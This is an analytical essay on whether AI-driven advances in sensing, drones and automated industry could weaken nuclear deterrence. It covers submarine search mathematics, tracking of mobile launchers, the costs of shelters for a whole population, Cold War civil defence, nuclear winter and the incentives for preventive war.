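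Two studies disagree about how much new technology will expose submarines. In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI. He found that only AI applied to passive sonar would improve detection, and only gradually, so a threat to missile submarines was highly unlikely in the coming decades. The Australian study *Transparent Oceans?* looked ahead to the 2050s and warned that submarines might be unable to avoid detection. It considered broad areas of future science, while Sanchez assessed particular technologies, so they disagree partly about how much to expect from future discoveries.

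One such discovery might involve neutrinos, particles that a submarine's reactor emits in enormous numbers and that no shield can stop. Nearly all of them also pass through detectors, so one existing detector uses 50,000 tons of water to catch a few. Pimpale hopes physicists can make detectors vastly smaller, but calls part of the idea speculative.

### Searching an ocean

Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, expects missile submarines to remain a reliable second-strike force for the next 20 years and beyond. His argument starts with the mathematics of searching. If a target stays still, a searcher can sweep the area in strips and be sure of finding it. A moving submarine may slip into a strip that the searcher has already covered. In the simplest model, which assumes perfect sensors and a submarine that isn't trying to evade them, the chance of finding it is:

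P = 1 − e^(−t/T)

Here *T* is the time needed to sweep the whole area once and *t* is the time spent searching. If one sweep takes ten days, the searcher needs 30 days for a 95% chance of finding a given submarine and 46 days for 99%. If five submarines are at sea, the chance of finding all of them in 30 days is only 77%.

The searcher also has to keep track of the submarines it has already found while looking for the rest. A submarine that escapes tracking and moves at five knots could be anywhere in an area of about 27,000 square kilometres ten hours later, nearly as large as the area the old hydrophones left to search.

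Doubling the number of searchers would halve *T* but also produce more false alarms. A network might have to classify millions of sounds an hour. If it mistook noise for a submarine once in every 10,000 sounds, it would raise 100 false alarms for every million sounds. Less sensitive software would raise fewer false alarms but miss more submarines.

AI could recognise submarines better, but Stefanick points out that above a certain density of false alarms, tracking software can lose its targets even with unlimited computing power. The attacker would then need better data, either from better sensors or from sensors closer to the submarines.

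### Undersea drones in large numbers

Drones could bring the sensors closer to submarines. American submarines have tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean to hide in. As a rough estimate, if each drone could detect a submarine within ten kilometres, it would cover 314 square kilometres, and watching 30 million square kilometres continuously would take at least 95,000 drones. If quieter submarines halved the detection range, the number would rise to 380,000.

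The Sea of Okhotsk, where some Russian missile submarines probably patrol, covers about 1.6 million square kilometres. About 5,000 drones could watch it under the same assumption.

An economy that built hundreds of millions of robots could probably afford either fleet. An industrial explosion would help an attacker most in this kind of search, because today's navies have very few vehicles for it. The United States had 96 attack submarines in 1985 and 50 in 2022, and it needs them for many other jobs.

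The drones would still have to be able to trail a submarine. A passive sensor gives the direction of a sound but not its distance, so several drones have to share what they hear, and their signals can reveal their positions. They must also keep up with a nuclear submarine for weeks without making much noise. Diesel engines are loud, and a small drone's sensors sit close to its engine. Stefanick thinks drones are unlikely to trail missile submarines reliably within the next decade or two. Pimpale is more hopeful because he expects AI to let drones navigate and make decisions on their own, and small nuclear power sources to give them enough endurance.

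The United States and China, the two likely attackers, would face different problems. The United States would know roughly where to look for Chinese submarines, but its drones would have to survive among Chinese ships, aircraft and mines. China would have to search far more ocean for American submarines, but would face less opposition. Horowitz (2026) told a US congressional commission that China was developing undersea drones and an ocean-sensing programme called Transparent Oceans, but warned that public information about both was limited.

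### Tracking mobile launchers

A mobile launcher is much easier to detect than a submarine because it is a large truck on a road. Russia and China normally keep their mobile launchers in garrisons, so tracking matters only once the launchers leave.

Radar satellites are the best tool for finding mobile missile launchers, since they work at night and through cloud. Most current ones pass over a given place about every half hour. A launcher driving at 60 kilometres an hour could travel 30 kilometres in that time, leaving up to 2,800 square kilometres to search. With a satellite every five minutes, the area would shrink to about 80 square kilometres. Winter-Levy said in the 80,000 Hours interview that attack plans in published studies involve bombarding the whole area where a launcher might be, so a smaller area takes fewer warheads.

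In *Hide and Seek*, MacDonald (2021) estimated how many satellites it would take to track launchers continuously. He designed several constellations, simulated how often each would detect the launchers, and calculated how much ground an attacker would have to hit given the remaining uncertainty about where they were. He found that continuous tracking would take at least 50 satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars in total. If costs fell tenfold, as Pimpale predicts, the total would be a few tens of billions, which the United States or China could easily afford.

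But MacDonald thought countermeasures were a bigger obstacle than price. He found that cheap ones, some of which countries already had, could defeat the satellites. His later *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* (2023) argues that other scholars underestimated the difficulty of tracking launchers because they assumed crews would operate them badly, and that simple changes in how crews operate would keep the launchers safe today.

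In an earlier, less reassuring Chinese study, *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, Li (2007) doubted that a proposed American radar system could track China's launchers continuously if China took countermeasures. But he concluded that the launchers still might not survive an attack, because the United States had so many warheads. An automated arms industry could increase that number further.

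### Hiding, decoys and protected waters

The simplest way to hide a launcher from radar is to cover the road with metal mesh, which blocks radar waves much as the mesh in a microwave oven's door blocks microwaves. A layer of cloth over the mesh hides the launcher from cameras. Mountains also help, because radar satellites look sideways and ridges block their view into parts of deep valleys. Pimpale estimates that a country could put up netting, build decoys and deploy jammers within months.

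He expects the attacker to respond with new sensors, such as lasers that detect exhaust fumes seeping through the mesh. The defender could then seal and ventilate its tunnels or use electric launchers. By then, it would have turned a cheap force that can go almost anywhere into an expensive one confined to a few tunnels. The United States considered a similar network of shelters for its MX missile and abandoned it. This is a good argument that better sensors could force a rival to spend heavily, but a weaker one that they could disarm it, since the attacker still wouldn't know which part of a tunnel to hit.

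Mass production would also help a country hide its launchers. If a country with 100 launchers built nine convincing decoys for each, an attacker would have to track and destroy 1,000 vehicles. A decoy needs no missile, so even a less advanced industry could probably make one for far less than a real launcher. But decoys also need crews, or software that can imitate a crew.

At sea, a defender can play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers to create false targets. It can also hunt the hunters. Stefanick compares two searches that take place at once, with the attacker looking for a missile submarine and the defender looking for the attacker. If the defender's sensors make detections at a rate *a* and the attacker's at a rate *b*, the chance that the defender succeeds first is:

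a/(a + b)

If the defender installs enough sensors to search three times as fast as the attacker, it has a 75% chance of finding the attacker first. Sensors are much easier to install and repair near home, which favours Russia and China in their protected waters. A missile submarine that is being followed can also expose its pursuer by sailing past friendly sensors. Stefanick therefore expects new undersea technology to protect missile submarines sooner than it threatens them.

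Defenders could also attack satellites and move their launchers during the resulting gaps in coverage. This would be very provocative in peacetime but more likely in a crisis. A constellation of hundreds of satellites would be harder to blind than one of 50, so mass production would help the side hunting the launchers.

### A plan that nobody can rehearse

The defender only has to make the attacker doubt that it has found everything, since even one missed submarine could retaliate. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy and Lalwani stressed that netting and decoys don't require AI as good as the attacker's. Lalwani also noted that to know a rival's forces perfectly, an attacker would have to be certain it had seen through every deception.

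An attacker could test parts of its plan, such as by following one submarine for a month or firing missiles at a copy of a silo. But it couldn't rehearse destroying every weapon at once against an enemy that was trying to stop it. A leader would therefore have to launch hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons based on a computer model's prediction of success. Even destroying the enemy's government might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister with instructions for that case, and the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to trigger a response if an attack killed its leaders.

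The United States had the only nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and didn't use that advantage to attack the Soviet Union. Winter-Levy explained that American leaders doubted the public would accept such an attack and didn't want another war. This is only one case, and those leaders had far fewer bombs than a modern attacker would have.

How much certainty a leader would need is a political question. Many academics think destroying 90% of an arsenal is pointless, because the remaining 10% could still devastate the attacker. American policy has long reflected a different view, called damage limitation, that losing two cities is far better than losing twenty. A president who held that view might still not start a nuclear war, but might take greater risks in a crisis.

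Pimpale suggests that a country with such an advantage might not have to use it, since a rival that expected to lose everything might give in. But the rival would have to believe the threat, and showing it convincing evidence would also help it design countermeasures. If the stronger country kept its methods secret, the rival might not be convinced.

### Progress faster than countermeasures

These objections assume that defenders have time to respond. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing improve ten times as fast, so that the next ten years bring a century of progress. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class missile submarines. Before the last one's first patrol, sensing would already be 50 years ahead of what anyone would have expected by the end of that submarine's service life.

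This example is an illustration, not a forecast, and a century of progress at today's pace might still not overcome the limits of noise, depth and distance. Researchers would also have to test new sensors at sea, which takes time however quickly AI designs them. But submarines have a weakness as a deterrent because they take years to build and stay in service for decades. Pimpale estimates that even with very advanced AI, a new submarine would take five to seven years, while new satellites might take only one or two. A country whose submarines had become easy to find would have to depend on decoys and new patrol routes until it could replace them.

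Winter-Levy and Lalwani concede much of this. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy said the outcome depends on whether AI gives one side an advantage faster than the other can adapt. If it does, there could be dangerous periods in which a first strike looks possible. Lalwani said a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from below human ability to far above it within weeks or months, could "really change the calculus" on deterrence. They still expect armed forces to take much longer than that to test and learn to trust a new capability.

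They also pointed out that some advances would be much easier to notice than others. A rival would see dozens of new radar satellites and would probably discover tens of thousands of undersea drones, so it would have time to respond. But it might never notice new software that found its submarines in recordings the other side had already made. The most dangerous surprise might therefore come from better analysis of existing data, which wouldn't require an industrial explosion.

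## Bunkers for a whole population

A country that couldn't be sure of finding all of its rival's missiles might try to shelter its people from the ones it missed.

### The claim and the objections to it

In a 2023 online discussion of AI policy, one commenter argued that AGI could make bunkers work for a whole country. The commenter wrote that nuclear powers can hold one another hostage because people live in dense cities that a few warheads can destroy, and that industry also depends on skills that exist only in the heads of specialists, who are expensive to train and replace.

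AGI that could do basic industrial tasks would reduce both weaknesses. Robots could build enough bunkers for everyone, and the commenter cited Switzerland as proof that a country can build that many. Once an AI had learned a skill, engineers could store copies of the trained model in many places, and the skill would survive as long as one copy did. After a war, robots would clear the rubble and put up prefabricated factories.

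Others in the discussion objected that bunkers would do little about the collapse of supply chains, especially for food. One wrote that feeding a country after a nuclear war would take biotechnology "bordering on magic". The first commenter replied that food would come from indoor hydroponic farms, which factories can make like any other product.

A second objection was that destroying things costs much less than building them, so a rival would simply add warheads. Modern economies are also networks that cope badly with shocks. The reply was that the rival wouldn't have enough warheads to destroy all the country's factories. If industry were spread across the whole territory, with every step of production done in more than one place, enough of it would survive even a thousand warheads for the country to rebuild.

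Some readers found the prospect repellent, and one thought most people might reasonably prefer death to life in a bunker beneath a radioactive wasteland. The commenter conceded that such a world was far from ideal but argued that people who gave up the technology would be helpless against rivals who kept it. That argument supports owning shelters as insurance, but it gives no reason to start a war and then live in them.

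The most practical critic doubted that a country with a large lead in AI would want a nuclear war, since it could get most of what it wanted through wealth and political influence. The commenter agreed that economic superiority was the better near-term aim, but thought a country would still need an answer to nuclear threats.

### What a shelter has to withstand

A nuclear explosion endangers people in several ways, and some are much easier to guard against than others.

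**Blast.** Most houses collapse when a blast wave raises air pressure about a third of a bar (5 pounds per square inch) above normal. Reinforced concrete can withstand several times as much if heavy doors and valves close every opening.

**Heat.** On a clear day, the flash from a one-megaton explosion can cause third-degree burns about 8 kilometres away. Any solid wall stops it, so it mainly threatens people who haven't reached a shelter.

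**Fallout.** An explosion near the ground throws up radioactive dust, which then settles over a large area downwind. About 6 centimetres of concrete halves the gamma radiation from this dust, so 60 centimetres cuts it roughly a thousandfold. The radiation also fades quickly at first:

D(t) = D₁ × t^(−1.2)

*D₁* is the dose rate one hour after the explosion and *t* is the time in hours. The rate falls about tenfold for each sevenfold increase in time, to a tenth after seven hours, a hundredth after two days and a thousandth after two weeks. If the rate started at 10 sieverts an hour, enough to kill anyone in the open, it would be about 0.01 sieverts an hour after two weeks. A person outdoors would then receive a nuclear worker's usual yearly limit in two hours. People could leave briefly for water or repairs, but they couldn't go back to farming.

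In the firestorm that British bombing caused in Hamburg in 1943, thousands of people died in intact basement shelters, many of them from carbon monoxide poisoning. Filters for dust and war gases don't remove carbon monoxide, so a shelter under a burning city has to close its air intake and rely on the air inside until the fire dies down.

**Isolation.** The other dangers last from seconds to weeks, but a shelter's occupants may need food, clean water, medicine and sanitation for much longer. This requirement is the biggest reason some shelters cost more than others.

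### The area one warhead endangers

For a given blast pressure, the radius of damage follows the cube-root rule that also applies to attacks on silos:

R = R₁ × W^(1/3)

*R₁* is the radius for a one-kiloton explosion and *W* is the warhead's power in kilotons. A warhead eight times as powerful covers only four times the area, so eight small warheads endanger twice as much ground as one large warhead with the same total power.

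The table applies the rule to explosions at ground level. The radius for houses comes from a 1979 study by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress at the time. The basement shelter can withstand one bar, the Swiss standard for ordinary shelters. For deep shelters, *The B61-based "Robust Nuclear Earth Penetrator"* gives a destruction range of 150 to 250 metres when a one-megaton warhead explodes just below the surface. The table uses the upper figure.

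| Where people are | Radius, 1 megaton | Area, 1 megaton | Area, 100 kilotons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary houses | 4.3 km | 58 km² | 12.5 km² |
| Basement shelters | 2.5 km | 20 km² | 4.2 km² |
| Deep shelters in rock | 0.25 km | 0.2 km² | 0.04 km² |

In a city with 5,000 people per square kilometre, the blast alone from a 100-kiloton warhead would endanger about 62,000 people if everyone were in houses, 21,000 if everyone were in basement shelters and 200 if everyone were in deep shelters. If the warhead exploded high above the city instead, the blast would endanger nearly three times as many people in houses, but there would be far less fallout.

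Basement shelters thus cut the danger from blast by about two-thirds, and a rival could cancel that protection by tripling its warheads. Suppose instead that a country of 340 million people put everyone in deep bunkers of 1,000 people each, spaced so that no warhead could destroy two. A rival that hit 4,000 bunkers with 4,000 warheads would kill 4 million people directly, just over 1% of the population. The 2023 claim that bunkers could protect a population from blast is therefore right, but only for deep bunkers, which no country has built for its whole population.

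### The Swiss system

Switzerland has come closest to having bunkers for its whole population. A 1963 law required builders to include a shelter in every new dwelling. The country now has about 370,000 private and public shelters and, in principle, a place for every resident, according to *Shelters for the population*, an online guide from the Swiss Federal Office for Civil Protection (BABS). The office's brochure, *Der Schutzraum*, puts the total at about nine million places.

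The smallest shelters hold five people and the largest more than a thousand. Each has a reinforced concrete shell, blast doors, an emergency exit, and a ventilation system with a blast valve and a gas filter. Shelters must be furnished with bunk beds and dry toilets. Swissinfo's *Switzerland trying to keep nuclear shelters up and running* adds that the law requires at least one square metre per person, and that designers generally plan for stays of 14 days. They chose that period because of how fast fallout decays.

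BABS currently plans for much shorter stays, with people using the shelters repeatedly for a few hours or days at a time, although a stay of several weeks is technically possible. Households are supposed to bring their own food, and the government advises them to keep a week's supply and nine litres of water per person. Only the large shelters have kitchens and their own water supply. The Swiss system could protect people from blast and the worst of the fallout, but it does not provide for a year without harvests.

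Owners have five days to make a shelter ready, and most shelters aren't ready now. Swissinfo reports that people use them as wine cellars, storerooms and party rooms. The canton of Bern has shelter places for 107% of its residents, while Geneva has places for 76%.

Ageing equipment is a bigger problem than wine storage. VBS's *Änderung der Zivilschutzverordnung (Schutzbauten)* (2025) explains why the Swiss defence department wants to replace ventilation units and filters after 40 years, even if they look intact. Inspectors can't tell whether a sealed gas filter still works by looking at it, or whether a ventilator does by running it briefly. Some of the smallest shelters may not be worth repairing. Swissinfo reported on an unpublished official plan to abolish private shelters with fewer than seven places, partly because nobody makes their ventilation units any more. BABS now says it has no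 plans to abolish small shelters altogether.

The new rules took effect on 1 January 2026. BABS's *Umsetzung Konzept Schutzbauten* (2025) lists beds and toilets for public shelters that never received them, and estimates that renewing the separate command posts and civil protection facilities will cost 220 million francs over 15 years. The cantons' funds for the population's shelters held about 880 million francs at the end of 2022. VBS acknowledges that many cantons doubt this will be enough.

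A rich, stable country with compulsory shelters has therefore needed decades to build its system and has struggled to maintain it. Automated industry could help with both, since robots could pour concrete and also inspect and replace filters. But robots couldn't make voters care about the shelters. Many cantons knew that the shelters were ageing, yet charged less than the law allowed and spent some of the money on other things.

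### The price for 340 million people

VBS puts the extra cost of a shelter at an average of 1,400 francs per place, based on calculations by independent engineers. Property owners who don't build a shelter pay the same amount per place into public funds. The estimate is low for other countries because it covers only the extra cost of building a shelter instead of an ordinary cellar. Most new Swiss buildings would have a cellar anyway, but many American houses have none.

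Germany, which had shelter places for only about 3% of its people during the Cold War, is a better guide for a country starting almost from nothing. Gebbeken (2025), in *Die deutsche Schutzraumstrategie*, estimates that each new place would cost €2,000 in a simple shelter and up to €10,000 in a better one.

| Cost per place | Cost for 340 million people | After a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 francs (Swiss, added to a cellar) | 476 billion francs | 48 billion francs |
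| €2,000 (German, simple) | €680 billion | €68 billion |
| €10,000 (German, better) | €3.4 trillion | €340 billion |

Bunkers for the whole US population would cost roughly $600 billion to $4 trillion today. The United States spends about $2 trillion a year on all construction, so even the cheapest version would cost more than a quarter of that. If costs fell tenfold, the cheapest version would take less than a tenth of one year's defence budget and the most expensive about half.

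Gebbeken writes that Germany has neither the money for nationwide shelters nor the people and equipment to build them quickly. An industrial explosion would supply all of these, and shelters need no new science and very few chips, so they are one of the more plausible uses of automated industry. A country could also spend the same budget on better shelters rather than cheaper ones, and the blast figures suggest that deeper ones would be worth the money.

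It is less clear that shelters would cost less than the extra warheads a rival would need to offset them. Suppose the rival has 1,000 warheads that can reach their targets and wants 2,000 more to cancel the effect of basement shelters. If each new missile carries ten warheads and costs $100 million, the round figure used earlier for missile defence, the rival spends $20 billion. The shelters cost at least $600 billion, or at least 30 times as much. If shelters cost a tenth as much, they would still cost at least three times as much as the missiles. With the same saving, shelters would be cheaper than the missiles if each missile carried only one warhead.

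Gebbeken also points out that no normal bunker protects against a direct hit, and that people have only a few minutes to reach one. Swiss law allows a walk of up to 30 minutes in the lowlands and an hour in the mountains. VBS admits that many commuters are far from their assigned places during the day, and the government is working on a separate plan for them.

A country that struck first would have more time to shelter its people, because it would choose the moment. It could sound the alarm as it launched, giving them at least half an hour before most of its rival's surviving missiles arrived. But the shelters would still be full of stored belongings, such as wine and bicycles. If the government cleared and stocked them beforehand, its rival would notice and could put its submarines to sea.

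### The Cold War debate

American officials debated this long before anyone connected it to AI. In 1957 the Gaither committee, a panel of experts that advised President Eisenhower, recommended spending about $25 billion on fallout shelters. Eisenhower didn't adopt the plan. In 1958 the strategist Herman Kahn led a RAND study of civil defence, and engineers sketched a shelter for it that would hold four million people about 800 feet beneath Manhattan.

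Kahn's immediate proposal was much more modest. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), he asked for about $500 million for radiation meters, research, and preparations to use existing buildings as fallout shelters. He argued that nuclear wars could have very different outcomes and that governments should care about the difference. In a famous table, he estimated that a country would need one year to recover economically with 2 million dead, ten years with 20 million dead, and a century with 160 million dead. Critics found it monstrous to put such numbers in a table, and they also objected that Kahn had little evidence for the recovery times.

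President Kennedy asked Congress for more civil defence money in 1961, during the Berlin crisis. Most of it went towards finding and marking basements that could serve as fallout shelters. By the mid-1960s, officials had identified shelter space for more than 100 million people, but it offered little protection against blast. Spending then declined. In 1982 the Reagan administration proposed a $4.2 billion programme based mainly on evacuating cities, but Congress refused to fund most of it.

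The Soviet Union took civil defence more seriously. In a 1978 study, American intelligence agencies estimated that it had over 100,000 people working on civil defence full-time, and shelters for about 110,000 leaders. Its blast shelters could hold between 10% and 20% of the urban population, and the rest would have to leave the cities.

In 1965 the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, gave Congress estimates of how many people would die in a Soviet attack on American cities in the 1970s, with and without a $5 billion programme of fallout shelters.

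| Timing of the attack on cities | Deaths without the programme | Deaths with the programme |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 149 million | 120 million |
| After an attack on military targets | 122 million | 90 million |

The 1978 study estimated that the Soviet Union would suffer well over 100 million dead and injured if its government had only a few hours to prepare. With a week or more to evacuate the cities and protect the evacuees, casualties might fall to the low tens of millions. In these estimates, warning time made a larger difference than concrete shelters did. The study assumed that the United States wouldn't aim at the evacuees, and neither government ever tried to move a whole urban population.

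The charge that shelters are preparation for a first strike had some basis in Kahn's argument. He wanted the United States to be able to threaten nuclear war in response to an invasion of Europe, and he thought the threat would be more convincing if Americans had some protection against Soviet retaliation. He wasn't proposing a surprise attack, but a Soviet planner could reasonably have concluded that better American shelters made an American first strike more likely. American hawks drew the same conclusion about Soviet shelters in the 1970s.

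The 1978 intelligence study judged, contrary to the hawks, that Soviet leaders couldn't have much confidence in their civil defences and that the programme wouldn't embolden them to run a higher risk of nuclear attack. Switzerland's shelters are also evidence against the hawks' charge, since nobody suspects a country without nuclear weapons of planning a first strike. Rivals' interpretation of a shelter programme would therefore depend on which weapons the country has.

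### Factories and power after an attack

People would need a working economy when they left their shelters. The 2023 argument depends on industry having spread so widely that bombs couldn't destroy much of it. The land area supports this, since a thousand 100-kiloton warheads exploding at ground level would wreck houses over 12,500 square kilometres, less than 0.2% of the mainland United States.

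Today's industry is far more concentrated than that. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that a Soviet attack on American oil refineries, using ten missiles with a total of 80 warheads, would destroy about two-thirds of the country's refining capacity and kill about 5 million people. An automated economy might have similar weak points in its chip factories, data centres and large transformers. A warhead that exploded high above the atmosphere could also damage electrical equipment across much of a continent, though experts disagree about how badly.

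If a share *s* of industry survived and the rest could double in a time *T*, full recovery would take:

recovery time = T × log₂(1/s)

An economy that kept one-eighth of its capacity and doubled every year would recover in three years. But the recovery time depends on whichever essential industry kept the smallest share of its capacity. A country that kept half its steelworks and one-sixty-fourth of its transformer plants might need six years, unless it could convert other factories to make transformers.

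Stored skills would help here, as the commenter argued. Copies of an AI model take up little space, so a country could keep thousands of them underground. Running them is harder. At Binder's cost per worker for computing equipment, replacing ten million people would take about $33 billion, which is affordable, but the equipment and its power supply would also have to survive.

Even after a quick recovery, the winner of the war would be far behind any automated country that had stayed out. Such a country would double its output three times during those three years. The winner, having only regained its pre-war output, would produce an eighth as much as a neighbour that had started level with it. One participant in the 2023 discussion made a similar point about a war to stop a rival's AI, saying that the countries that stayed out would be the ones competing afterwards.

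### Nuclear winter and food

Burning cities could also change the climate. In the nuclear winter theory, firestorms lift soot into the stratosphere, where rain can't wash it out and it blocks sunlight for years. Tegmark (2015), in *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective*, argues that progress in computing has made simulations of nuclear winter more accurate, and maps the cooling one simulation predicts for the first two summers after a full-scale war between the United States and Russia.

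More recent work has estimated the hunger this cooling would cause. Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues calculated in *Nature Food* in 2022 that a war which put 150 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere would cut the world's production of food calories by about 90% within a few years. They estimated that more than five billion people could die, most of them in countries no warhead had hit.

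The amount of soot matters most, and it is very uncertain. In 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, simulated a smaller war between India and Pakistan and found that most of the soot stayed too low to cause a nuclear winter. Robock's group replied that the simulation included too little fuel for the fires. In 2025 the US National Academies reviewed the subject and found large gaps in what scientists know, including how much material would burn and how high the smoke would rise. A strike on remote silos would probably produce less soot than one on cities, but Pimpale notes that retaliation would target cities and industry.

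Hydroponic farms could feed the United States through such a winter only with far more electricity than the country generates now. A person needs about 2,100 kilocalories a day, or 2.4 kilowatt-hours. Lamps waste some of the electricity, plants waste most of the light, and people can eat only part of the plant. If 2% of the electricity ended up as food, an optimistic figure for staple crops, each person would need about 120 kilowatt-hours a day. For 340 million people, this comes to about 15,000 terawatt-hours a year, roughly three and a half times what American power stations generate now.

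An industrial explosion could eventually supply this much electricity. In Binder's model, electricity output doubles twice in about six years. That would give the country four times today's supply, but the farms and existing uses together would need about four and a half times. The country would also have to protect its power stations, and it couldn't depend on solar panels under a dark sky.

Storing grain in silos would feed the population far more cheaply. At about 0.6 kilograms a day each, 340 million people would eat 75 million tonnes a year, less than a fifth of the annual American grain harvest. At $250 a tonne, five years' supply would cost a little over $90 billion, plus storage. This is a strong reply to the objection about food, stronger than the commenter's, and a government could stockpile the grain without AGI. The diet would be short of fat, protein and vitamins, which factories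 could add.

Researchers have also looked for food that would grow in the cold. Florian Jehn and colleagues estimated in 2024 that seaweed farms in tropical seas could expand within 9 to 14 months to supply the equivalent of 45% of the food that people need. Seaweed contains too much iodine for people to eat all of it, so some would have to go to animals or fuel. Other groups study protein from microbes that live on natural gas or hydrogen. Most of these plans depend on ships, ports and international trade, and many countries might refuse to trade with one that had just started a nuclear war.

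### Saving lives and choosing war

McNamara's figures support both sides of the argument about shelters. A $5 billion programme that saves about 30 million lives is extremely good value if war happens. But the war would still kill at least 90 million Americans, and no president would choose that over peace because the toll without shelters might have been 120 million.

The Soviet Union lost about 27 million people in the Second World War and restored its industry to the pre-war level within a few years. Kahn and others cited this as evidence that a country could recover from a nuclear war. It is good evidence about recovery, but Soviet leaders didn't choose that war, and for decades afterwards they tried hard to avoid another on their own territory.

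Shelters would affect a decision to attack mainly when the expected retaliation was already small. Suppose a first strike and interceptors had reduced it to ten 100-kiloton warheads, each aimed at a city with 5,000 people per square kilometre. By the earlier estimate, basement shelters would reduce the number of people in the area of severe blast from about 620,000 to 210,000, and deep shelters would reduce it to 2,000. A leader who had accepted the idea of damage limitation might find 2,000 low enough to influence the decision, though ten cities would still be wrecked and millions of people left homeless.

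A government could have more confidence in its shelters than in its interceptors, because engineers can test a concrete wall with real explosions and its strength doesn't depend on an enemy's decoys. But no test could show whether millions of people would reach their places in time and stay there. Shelters also wouldn't help against weapons designed to outlast them, such as the "salted" bombs that Pimpale lists among a threatened country's possible responses. These contain materials such as cobalt that would make fallout dangerous for years instead of weeks, though no country is known to have built one.

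Stored skills are more troubling than bunkers because they could let a ruler do without people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Such a ruler could lose much of the population and keep most of the state's power. Deep shelters for the leadership, the data centres and some of the factories would be enough, and would cost a small fraction of what it would take to protect everyone. The Soviet shelter programme had similar priorities, with places for nearly all the leaders but at most a fifth of the people in the cities.

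## How rivals would respond

Pimpale estimates that a country trying to escape nuclear retaliation would need three to five years to build a fleet of interceptors and two to four years to build a network for finding submarines. Rivals could watch most of this work from space. For several years, the leading country would appear to be preparing a disarming strike but could not yet survive the response.

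Pimpale expects rivals to react before any of these projects is complete. Governments that believed AI might weaken their deterrents would have reasons to build more warheads, shorten the time their leaders have to decide, and target the other side's chip industry. These reactions would be dangerous whether or not the defences would have worked.

### When war looks better than waiting

A state wages preventive war to stop a rival from becoming too strong later. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that states have done this when they feared that a rival would gain a decisive advantage. It cites Dale Copeland's *The Origins of Major War* (2000), which explains the First World War this way. In July 1914, German leaders expected Russia's new railways and larger army to be ready by about 1917, and Copeland argues that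 they chose to fight while they could still win.

War destroys much of what the two sides are fighting over, so both should prefer a deal. The political scientist James Fearon explained in 1995 why they may not reach one. A rising country can promise to treat its weaker rival well, but once it is strong, it has no reason to keep the promise.

An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Two countries dispute things worth 100 points in total: 10 points for the years while one of them automates its industry, and 90 for the time afterwards. The winner of a war takes everything, and fighting costs each side 20 points. If the declining country's chance of winning is *p* now and *q* later, its options are worth:

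war now = 100p − 20

waiting = 10 + (90q − 20), or 10 if the bracket is negative

The rival can offer the declining country at most 10 points today. Later, the rival has to concede only what the declining country could gain by fighting, which is the amount in the bracket. If the declining country would gain nothing by fighting, it gives in and gets nothing.

Suppose the countries are evenly matched now, so war is worth 30 points. Both sides would prefer an even split, worth 50 points each, but nobody can guarantee it. If the declining country's chance of winning later falls to 10%, waiting is worth only 10 points, and war looks better. If the chance falls only to 45%, waiting is worth 30.5 points, slightly more than war. Preventive war is therefore most tempting when power shifts far and fast, as it would in an industrial explosion.

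Nuclear weapons make war much less attractive. Suppose a nuclear war would mean a loss of 1,000 points, and a preventive war has a 5% chance of becoming one. The expected loss from war rises from 20 points to 70, so war now is worth −20 and waiting is better. In this example, any risk of nuclear war above 2% is enough to deter a preventive war.

That result assumes the declining country would merely get nothing if it gave in. A government that expected its rival to overthrow it might put the loss at 100 points. Waiting would then be worth −90, while war, with an even chance of being overthrown, would be worth −70, so the government would fight despite the 5% risk of nuclear war.

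Rendall and colleagues doubt that leaders would attack a nuclear power over AI. Many would dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and the research would look harmless, as would new steelworks, even more so. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and thousands of interceptors in orbit would look threatening to a country that relied on its missiles for deterrence.

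The United States faced a similar choice in 1963 and 1964, when American officials studied ways to destroy China's nuclear sites and sounded out the Soviet Union about helping. They decided against an attack, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. The United States held back even though China could not have retaliated with nuclear weapons, which is some evidence that leaders need a very strong reason to start a preventive war.

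### More warheads and quicker launches

The least dangerous response for a rival is to build more nuclear weapons. At the Congressional Budget Office's estimated prices, a defender would have to spend $1.7 trillion on armed satellites to match 100 new missiles that cost its rival $10 billion.

New silos would help less against a first strike than mobile launchers or submarines, because an attacker with modern missiles needs only about two warheads to destroy each silo. Mobile launchers and submarines are harder to find, but they take longer to build or cost more to protect. Pimpale thinks a larger arsenal would work in the short term. It would fail if AI made each countermeasure cheaper than the weapon it was meant to defeat.

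This response is slow. According to *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), the United States began building its first Columbia-class submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031, and even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. The paper suggests preparing many different ways to strike back, including weapons the United States once developed but never deployed, but admits that this could start an arms race. An arms race would face few legal obstacles, since New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026.

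Putting existing weapons on higher alert is quicker and costs little, but it raises the risk of an accident. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight on clouds for American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the warning to be a false alarm. If a country had ten serious false alarms a year, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of starting a war, the chance of an accidental war over ten years would be almost 10%.

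Launch on warning also fails if the warning comes too late. Pimpale notes that a submarine's missile on a low, flat path could travel 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes, and that AI could find software flaws that delay or confuse the warning system. An attack on submarines by undersea drones might not set off a missile warning.

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, describe more extreme measures. A president could give more officers the authority to launch, so that an assassination would not prevent retaliation. A state could also build a "dead hand" system that fires its missiles automatically unless its leaders send a coded signal at regular intervals. Both measures would make retaliation harder to prevent, but would also make an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely.

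Rendall and colleagues think automatic nuclear launch might appeal to weaker states that are falling further behind. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but a government that expected to lose its deterrent might abandon such a promise.

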